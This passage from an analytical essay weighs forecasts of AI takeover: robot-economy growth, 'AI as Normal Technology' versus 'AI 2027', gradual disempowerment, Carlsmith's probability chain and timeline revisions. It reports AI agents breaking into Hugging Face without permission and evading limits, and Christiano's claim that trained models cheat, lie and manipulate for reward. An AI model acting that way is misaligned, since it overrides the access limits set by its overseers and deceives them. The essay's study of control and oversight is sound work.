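| More than 15 million | Only if things go unusually well |

*AI 2027* has factories making a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, by the end of 2028. If most of those are humanoids, that is two years ahead of an already optimistic estimate. If they are simpler machines, the number is unremarkable, because companies already make about 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, and they leave out robots that help build robots. Superintelligent management and robot labor could both make growth faster, although robots could not contribute much until the first few waves of factories had produced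 them.

Replacing human workers would take longer still. If there were 10 million capable humanoid robots in 2030 and the number doubled every year, it would take about eight years to reach three billion, roughly the size of the world's workforce. Robots can work at night, so fewer might be enough. An AI might also seize robots that others had built. RAND warns that a single software update could put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control, though it thinks existing security practices could reduce the risk if companies applied them properly.

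The political scientist Francis Fukuyama objects that intelligence does not supply energy, minerals or political consent. Even growth of 10% a year, far slower than Binder's estimate, would double output in about seven years. Somebody would have to find the energy and materials for the added output, and people would have to accept the new mines, power lines and factories.

Binder denies that scarce raw materials are a hard barrier, and he seems to be right about the total supply of energy. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, which leaves room for around twelve doublings. Fukuyama's objection is stronger as a point about speed, because minerals can't be used until someone has dug a mine. It is strongest as a point about consent, because no input-output table can show whether governments would give an AI the land and power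 it asked for. Binder thinks annual doubling could happen even under heavy regulation, and that competition would make it hard for any country to hold back. In *AI 2027*, governments do give the AI what it asks for because each fears the other, so the robot economy depends on the AI having already persuaded them.

### How large a lead would be decisive?

A decisive strategic advantage depends on how fast the leader grows compared with everyone else. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether one country could outgrow the entire world and dominate it. Suppose a country starts with a quarter of world output, about the share of the United States, while output elsewhere grows by 3% a year:

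| Leader's growth | Time to overtake the rest of the world combined | Time to produce ten times as much as the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 17 years | 52 years |
| Doubles every year | 20 months | 5 years |
| Doubles every month | 7 weeks | 5 months |

At Fukuyama's 10%, other countries would have many years to copy the technology, form alliances or restrict exports. At Binder's rate they would have one or two years, less than many Western countries need to build a single large factory. The calculation assumes that the leader never runs short of imports and that nobody else adopts its methods, so it gives the shortest plausible times.

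Higher output would not guarantee dominance. A country with a small economy and a few nuclear weapons can still deter a much richer one, and a rival that expected to fall hopelessly behind might attack before that happened. An AI might also gain a decisive advantage without outproducing anyone if it already controlled the systems that its rivals' armies and governments relied on.

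## Would slow adoption and human institutions keep AI under control?

An AI system needs access to an army, a power grid or a company before it can use it against people, and people usually decide how much access a new technology gets. Slow adoption therefore helps protect against a sudden takeover of the wider economy. It offers much less protection against a takeoff inside an AI company, because that takeoff needs no outside customers, and it doesn't stop people from gradually handing decisions over to AI.

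The best-known case for relying on slow adoption and ordinary institutions is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, not to suggest that it is minor. They accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, and they reject the idea of a fast takeoff.

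### From a new method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages that many forecasts treat as one. Narayanan's slide presentation of the argument, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrates the stages with software. The third column lists limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe in their essays.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Hardware, cost, researchers crowding around the same ideas |
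| Products | An AI code editor | Unreliability, knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Habits and the time it takes to learn |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Reorganising firms and changing laws |

A breakthrough at the first stage can take decades to reach the last. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely affected productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed people.

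The delay is longest where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice and better data, but the process took more than two decades because companies could not safely put large numbers of unreliable cars on public roads. *AI as Normal Technology* also describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

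### Can people withhold power from a capable system?

The four stages support a claim about timing. Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about safety, which would matter even if AI spread quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. AI causes a loss of control only if its capability first gives it power and it then uses that power against people. In their view, those who fear superintelligence have largely given up on keeping capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on aligning the systems' aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep those systems from getting dangerous amounts of power. They have little faith in alignment as the main defence, partly because harm often depends on facts that a model doesn't have. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to determine whether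 the user is a salesperson or a fraudster.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that a person should approve everything an AI does, because reviewers end up approving whatever they see or a less careful competitor wins the business. Other kinds of engineering offer less extreme methods. An operator can give a program only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, or have a simpler and more reliable AI check them. A circuit breaker can stop the program when some measurement passes a safe limit. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of such supervision, much as factory workers now oversee machines.

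The incidents of 2026 suggest that these methods can work, since Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents by cancelling their passwords. But they also reveal a gap in the argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor assumed that organisations would let AI make important decisions only after it had proved reliable in less important ones. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone giving them access, and being careful about adopting AI can't prevent break-ins if an organisation's computers aren't secure.

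An AI might also persuade people to give it power. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. A year later, AI did better than champion debaters and professional fundraisers in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. This doesn't refute the prediction, as Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that giving a small bonus to charity is a poor test because people often donate willingly. But the results would refute a broader prediction that AI would hardly beat experts at persuasion of any kind.

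### How fast is AI spreading?

The figures for 2026 fit the four stages well. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures reported by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At half a percentage point a month, the share would take almost five years to reach 50%. If it kept growing by the same proportion every eight months, it would take a little under three. METR's time horizon more than triples in eight months if it doubles every 131 days.

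The effects on business results are smaller still. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. According to MIT Sloan, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match, so users weren't getting much more software that they wanted. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that economic growth is average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, whom many people expected AI to replace.

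AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, not the most cautious. Hospitals may still lack a good sepsis tool, but 76% of doctors in one survey had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another survey, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor object that counting users exaggerates AI's importance. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

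Both sides can be right, because many people can use a tool without their employers getting much more done. Informal use is also more worrying, since a hospital can't supervise AI it doesn't know its doctors are consulting.

Overall, the data support the prediction of slow economic effects. But they are poor evidence against a fast takeoff, because an AI company that automated all of its research would still count as one firm in the Census figures.

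### A takeoff with very few customers

The AI Futures Project's main reply is that its scenario requires only AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI quickly. AI companies face little regulation and are unusually good at using their own products. In 2025, 51% of surveyed government employees already used AI at least several times a week, and the American Defense Department had signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so they don't answer the part of this argument about armed forces.

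The evidence from Anthropic supports the first part. METR estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, at a time when only about a fifth of American firms used AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence. In their view, many of the limits on building and using powerful systems lie outside those systems, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligent system could help its owners remove these limits, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. The two sides therefore disagree about whether people who can say no to an AI company would keep saying no, which depends heavily on competition.

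Self-driving cars give some reason for optimism. Waymo had a cautious safety culture and became the market leader, while Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety caused much of this difference. They admit that social media developed differently because it's hard to prove that a company's algorithm caused a particular harm, and regulators were slow to act. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update, and millions of people kept using it.

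Research inside an AI company seems closer to social media than to cars. A car crash is visible immediately and usually has an obvious culprit, whereas OpenAI took eight days to notice that something was wrong after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Competition has also weakened at least one company's promises. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

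### What Narayanan and Kapoor now concede

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised their position after the summer's incidents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test AI. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas, such as hacking, while remaining weak in others.

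The first of these is a large concession. A year earlier, they had summarised their thesis by saying that AI's benefits and risks come from deploying it, not developing it, so people need not worry as much about the speed of development. But if a model can attack other companies during a test, its developer needs strong controls before deploying it.

Kapoor and Narayanan think their prediction of gradual change has held up. Agents misbehaved publicly while they were still bad at hiding what they did and far from able to do serious harm, and society reacted strongly. They say that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that future agents will need better ones. They want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and would spend additional money on control before alignment.

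Early warnings are useful only if they continue. A more capable agent might stop leaving obvious traces, as many safety researchers expect, and companies could learn to ignore incidents that do little damage. The July attack is good evidence that a warning can come in time, but not that every dangerous system will give one.

In November the two helped launch a research organisation, STABL. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the world needs evidence about the prospects of recursive self-improvement, a topic the original essay barely discussed. They still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities do.

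In late 2025 the two camps published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that AI able to do almost everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. The remaining dispute is therefore largely about whether such AI is coming soon and what could hold it back.

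### Resilience or restriction?

Thompson accepts that AI is spreading through the economy like a normal technology, but thinks its risks justify extraordinary government action. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI. The same is true of an AI system that attacks on its own initiative.

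They prefer resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Governments limited the spread of nuclear weapons partly by controlling enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, they argue, and openly available models are only months behind the best ones. If restrictions gain only a few months, governments should use that time to protect hospitals, schools and power grids, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Programs that find software flaws far faster than unaided humans have been freely available for years, and they became mainly defensive tools because defenders used them too. Buterin's proposals for countering a hostile superintelligence rest on similar reasoning.

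A few months could matter much more in a fast takeoff, when a short lead might mean a large gap in ability. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that releasing models openly prevents a few companies from becoming too powerful but could also make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They recommend cautiously promoting open models for now and being ready to change course. That plan requires somebody to recognise the danger in time, and developers can't recall a model once others have copied it.

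Resilience also depends on competent government, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at the patient work resilience requires. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures both camps want, such as transparency rules, outside audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

### How did institutions respond in 2026?

The companies responded first. After the July attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after another agent got past its limits, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, who rarely agree about regulation, all called for slower development, as The Indian Express' *How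 ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports.

The slowdown in releases was brief. By mid-November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, according to Zvi's *AI #195*.

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and *Forbes* reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Zvi, in *AI #188*, points to two more practical results: permission for the companies to agree on safety standards together, and a call for them to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. OpenAI has since begun to let evaluators in, at least in some form. The government also created an AI taskforce under Jay Clayton,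 whom Zvi, in *AI #189*, considers an excellent choice.

Binding rules are arriving more slowly. New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union has postponed its main duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the *National Law Review*.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a government agency. Anthropic had been promoting its own draft bill, which leaked in October. In *AI #191*, Zvi describes it as similar to but weaker than another proposal, the FRONTIER Act. In early December, Amodei was still setting out what federal legislation should contain.

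Institutions reacted within weeks to incidents that had done limited damage, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism. But the quickest measures were voluntary, and the companies that adopted them could end them. Such a response might be enough if many months of slow progress follow each warning, but it would be a poor defence against a takeoff that lasts less than a year.

### Losing control without a takeover

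*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even to AI systems that mostly do what their owners ask.

Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote, spend money and make other choices, and partly because these systems depend on people. A government that depends on its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars has good reasons to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did the work and generated the revenue, those reasons would weaken. Governments funded mainly by oil are a partial precedent, because they depend less on taxpayers and often listen to them less.

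Losing human control in one area can cause losses in another. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can lobby for laws that favour further replacement, while AI-written news and entertainment make the change seem natural. Each decision to use more AI may be sensible for whoever makes it, since a firm or country that refuses falls behind, so people could lose control without anyone intending it.

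People might keep the legal right to switch off the AI systems that ran their society but be unable to feed themselves without them. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate how slowly institutions adopt new tools with the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology. The same example suggests how hard it is to remove a system once everyone depends on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, concentrated power and weaker democracy are more important risks than a takeover, although they doubt that these would threaten humanity's existence. They expect businesses to keep people in charge because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes.

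That incentive shrinks as AI improves. Suppose a company's AI makes 1,000 decisions a day and each takes three minutes to check, for a total of 50 hours. If the AI gets one decision in 100 wrong, those 50 hours can catch ten mistakes. If it gets one in 10,000 wrong, catching a single mistake takes 500 hours of paid work. A manager would probably stop checking every decision, even if the rare mistakes were serious.

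Gradual disempowerment isn't inevitable. Retired people do little paid work and don't serve in armies, yet they have considerable political influence in many democracies because they vote. People could use their votes to secure income and legal rights before their labour loses its value. The comparison is imperfect, because most workers have older relatives and expect to retire themselves, which gives them reasons to look after retired people that AIs running an economy wouldn't have.

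Gradual disempowerment requires neither a fast takeoff nor an escape, so evidence against those events is not evidence against it. Slow adoption would give people more time to notice it, but the process is slow anyway.

### The dispute over a handover

By late 2026, AI researchers and executives were openly debating whether people should hand over society's most important decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," according to Common Dreams. He called on the industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate an agreement with China.

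Solving alignment would not settle the dispute, because people also disagree about whether to hand control to a superintelligent system that has the right aims. Zvi wrote in early December that many people, himself included, opposed doing so. But he also reported a growing recognition that strong forces would push towards a handover, and that every known alternative looks worse once superintelligence exists. He concluded that it would be irresponsible to keep trying to build superintelligence without a good plan for what happens afterwards. On this view, people need to make the important decision before the technology exists, while they still have the most influence over it.

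It's also unclear what would count as a handover. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets an interview with Narayanan as describing a future in which chief executives defer to AI on most or all big company decisions. If that reading is right, even a "normal" future could include something close to a handover. Executives would keep their titles and legal responsibility, but would have little reason to overrule an AI that was nearly always right.

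A law requiring a human to make the final decision would not prevent this, because the human could sign whatever the AI recommended. A better test is whether an organisation could still do its work without the system. A ministry that relied on AI could practise working without it for a week, just as hospitals test their backup generators before the power fails.

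## How far can forecasts of this kind be trusted?

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do in a year or two can be checked, and their record is respectable, although the predicted dates of major milestones have moved by years when forecasters changed a few inputs. Forecasts of an AI takeover have no such record, and they depend on combining judgements about several uncertain steps, which is easy to do badly.

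### Does multiplying the steps give the right answer?

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known attempt to assign a probability to the argument for AI takeover. He divided the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
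| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems without a tendency to seek power than to build ones that only look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith judged four of the six claims more likely than not, but the product of all six probabilities (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) is only about 5%. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, since the systems could arrive gradually at any time before 2070.

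Yudkowsky calls the usual mistake in such calculations the "multiple-stage fallacy". In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and multiplied these to get about 2%. Trump cleared all six. One result can't prove a 2% forecast wrong, but a candidate who has cleared three hurdles is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the fourth should be higher than 50%.

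Multiplying the average chances of several steps can greatly understate the risk of disaster if the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose disaster requires six steps, and there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control. Each step has a 90% chance of happening if it is and a 30% chance if it isn't. The average chance of each step is then 60%, and multiplying six of those gives about 5%. The correct chance of all six happening is about 27%.

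Carlsmith estimated the probability of each claim on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, so multiplying the probabilities is correct. The dispute is about whether his later estimates are high enough. If misaligned AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, people would have failed to control it at least once. His estimate of a 40% chance that they would go on failing might therefore be too low, though such damage might also frighten them into acting.

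A calculation for one path also leaves out other paths to the same outcome. If three independent paths each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 14%. However, the paths people list often share a step, such as AI becoming far more capable than humans, and combining them as though they were independent exaggerates the danger.

### How did AI 2027 get its dates?

The forecast behind *AI 2027* estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder. One of its methods was to extend the growth of METR's time horizon. In June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a physicist who writes as titotal, criticized this method. It mainly criticized a curve that grows faster than exponentially because each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

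If the first doubling takes T months, all the later ones together take 0.9T + 0.81T + 0.73T and so on, and the total is 10T. With a first doubling of five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, wherever it starts. This is singular growth, and it makes the model surprisingly indifferent to how good AI is today:

| Time horizon at the start | Months to reach a working year (2,000 hours), steady five-month doublings | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time |
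|---|---|---|
| One hour | 55 | 34 |
| One second | 114 | 45 |

On the faster curve, an AI that can only do one-second tasks is less than a year behind one that can do hour-long tasks. Titotal argued that the forecast gave little evidence for this curve, and that METR's few data points fitted many curves that imply very different futures. The forecast's reasoning was that an AI able to do anything a human can do must have an unlimited time horizon, so ordinary exponential growth can't continue all the way to that point. That is a reason to expect the trend to bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't establish when or by how much.

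Eli Lifland, who was responsible for much of the forecast, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected errors, but still thought faster-than-exponential growth plausible. He had never fully trusted the model. It gave December 2028 for the arrival of the superhuman coder, while his own median estimate was 2030.

The team replaced the model in December 2025 and changed it again in August 2026. By then they agreed with much of titotal's case. They wrote that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, and that disagreements about the shape of the curve lead to vastly different predictions. They now give most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. They also found that software improvements in the model had taken effect without anyone training a new AI to use them. Correcting this made very fast takeoffs less likely, as one would expect from Ord's argument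 about generation times.

The dates still depend heavily on judgement. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. No measurement could have settled which requirement was right. If a model's 80% horizon is one hour and growth is exponential, the old inputs put the automated coder almost six years away and the new ones less than four.

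### What is the forecasters' record?

The title of *AI 2027* gives its authors' most likely year for human-level AI, not their median, and they added a note in November 2025 to clarify this. For example, someone might give 2026 a 10% chance, 2027 20%, 2028 15%, 2029 10% and all later years 45%. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative chance first passes 50%. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, according to Astral Codex Ten. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, says on its *AI 2027* page that it gave less weight to an early arrival than the main team did.

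The team has since changed its forecasts several times. An "automated coder" is an AI that programs so well that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone, reached when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using the AI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
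|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 | Automated coder in early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Automated coder in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher around the end of 2028 | Superhuman AI researcher around 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

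Newspapers reported the longer timelines of December 2025 as a retreat. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays *The Guardian*, reported that the forecast for fully autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and that the new date for superintelligence was 2034. According to Longterm Wiki, the forecasters complained that the press had compared the old most likely year with the new medians, which made the change look larger than it was. Kokotajlo did acknowledge, though, that things were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

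In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They concluded that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. At that pace, the scenario's takeoff, which takes up most of 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay the takeoff further unless AI sped up the research.

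The 65% figure is an average across categories, and averaging the individual predictions instead would have given 75%. The estimate later rose to about 75% as more data came in, and by August 2026 it was a range of 70% to 90%.

An average can also hide a large error in the prediction that matters most. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. AI's contribution to research speed, which drives the rest of the scenario, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. A member of the AI 2027 team replied that the leading AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction. That revenue shows that customers find the systems useful, but not that AI is speeding up research.

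### Responsiveness or instability?

Nine months later, research speed looked like the scenario's best prediction instead of its worst. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR's report on Anthropic, that AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. In August, their most aggressive inputs had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

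They tried several ways of extending the new data:

| Method | Predicted date of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's judgement about what research to do | July to September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed from each index point | July or December 2027 |
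| Run the full model, keeping only the simulations that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

Most of the methods rely on data from the same company, and some on the same METR estimate, so the agreement between these dates is less reassuring than it looks. The last method also keeps only a small and unusual part of the model's predictions. If the model failed in August because it left something out, the simulations that match November's figure may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but could not reach strong conclusions. When they also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later.

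A large, sudden change in a forecast isn't in itself a sign of bad forecasting. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of being reached, and thinks there is a 4% chance that an upcoming report will be striking enough to raise that estimate to 90%. If the report is unremarkable, the estimate should fall only to about 48%. A good forecaster would therefore usually make small changes and very occasionally a huge one.

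But the report has to be reliable enough to justify the change. If the overall speed-up was 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, AI progress would have been only about 1.2 times as fast, which is within the range Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year. The case for a large update therefore depends on METR's central estimate.

Zvi thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but worries that some people went too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He also asks why the forecasters needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. If he is right, they were updating too slowly before November and may have overcorrected since.

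The forecasters published the reasons for their forecasts, revised them in both directions, and admitted mistakes, which few people who predict the future do. But within 19 months, Lifland's forecasts moved about two years later and then earlier again. This instability may be unavoidable, because in a process that feeds on itself, small differences in the rate of acceleration produce large differences in the date. A government would be unwise to plan around any one of these medians. Zvi similarly concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events take longer.

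### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano's view changed the debate in November 2026 because he had long been the leading defender of a gradual takeoff. He helped invent training models on human feedback, used to lead safety work at the American government's main AI agency, and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In three public lectures, published as Christiano (2026) in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

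Christiano has also given estimates for other questions. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary that there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. Unlike the coin flip, this is a forecast of what AI could do rather than what it would do. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano also told his audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and a material risk within six to 18 months.

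He reasons partly by analogy with mathematics, where he thinks AI produced more advances in October than the previous decade had. Machine learning resembles mathematics in many ways, and AI companies are trying much harder to automate it. He admits that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power. Those differences matter a great deal, because a mathematician can check a proof without running an experiment that occupies a data centre for weeks.

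The rest of his case concerns control. He thinks current training produces models that want high scores and will cheat, lie or manipulate people to get them, and that punishing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. In his view, the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover. But the agents didn't see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. The takeover argument needs both features, so the attack supports his warning about security much better than it supports a particular probability of takeover.

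Others looked at evidence from the same months and reached calmer conclusions. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares popular forecasts with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He reports that the length of real tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade, while real research is messier.

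Naam's data are a better guide to ordinary work than benchmark scores. But METR's doubling was at Anthropic, and Naam uses little or no data from that company, which has not published comparable figures. The companies may differ, or AI may be speeding up measurable progress without becoming able to handle long, untidy projects. Comparable records from Anthropic would help decide between these explanations. Naam's data also don't address Christiano's worry that a capable system would escape control by cheating, because Naam is testing a claim about capabilities.

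### What do larger groups of experts expect?

In 2023, AI researchers expected powerful AI much later than Christiano or the AI Futures Project do now. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and estimated from their answers a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked other respondents when every occupation would become fully automatable, and that estimate was 2116. The two questions describe almost the same outcome, but the estimates are nearly 70 years apart. The 2047 estimate was also 13 years earlier than the one from the previous survey, conducted only a year before. Forecasts from large groups of experts can therefore shift as much as those from small teams, and the wording of a question can affect the answer more than the evidence does.

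The median researcher surveyed gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. That is hard to compare with Christiano's even odds of an AI takeover. The survey covered all possible futures, while he assumed a reckless race, and some people might survive a takeover.

Experts have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. One question was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%. AI systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025.

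Specialists in long-range AI forecasting made a similar mistake. A comment on LessWrong's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of Ajeya Cotra's and Tom Davidson's earlier models. Cotra and Davidson were close on company spending and the price of computation, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a fourfold improvement, and 200% to a 243-fold one. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about an image-recognition task.

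Sceptics have track records too. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the *AI 2027* co-author Alexander accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of doubting, at each new generation of AI since 2019, that AI would get more intelligent. Alexander is hardly a neutral judge, but the charge is a fair reason to discount predictions that AI is about to stall. It is less effective against Pinker's separate argument that any mind must learn about the world through observation and experiment. That argument is about how much power intelligence brings, and better test scores don't refute it.

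There are reasons not to move all forecasts earlier. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred on most of its measures, and the economic effects of AI have lagged well behind its test scores. Even Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gave only a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge work would exist by 2027, and 50% by 2034. He called the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking.

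### Does being right about capability make takeover more likely?

Test results that show faster AI progress should raise estimates of the risk of takeover, but only through the steps of the forecast that concern capability. Suppose two people each think there is a 30% chance that superintelligence will arrive soon. One puts the chance that it would take over at 80%, and the other at 5%. If new test results raise their estimate of an early arrival to 70%, the first person's overall estimate of an early takeover rises from 24% to 56%, and the second's from 1.5% to 3.5%. Both should worry more, but their estimates still differ by a factor of 16, because the results were equally likely on either view of what superintelligence would do.

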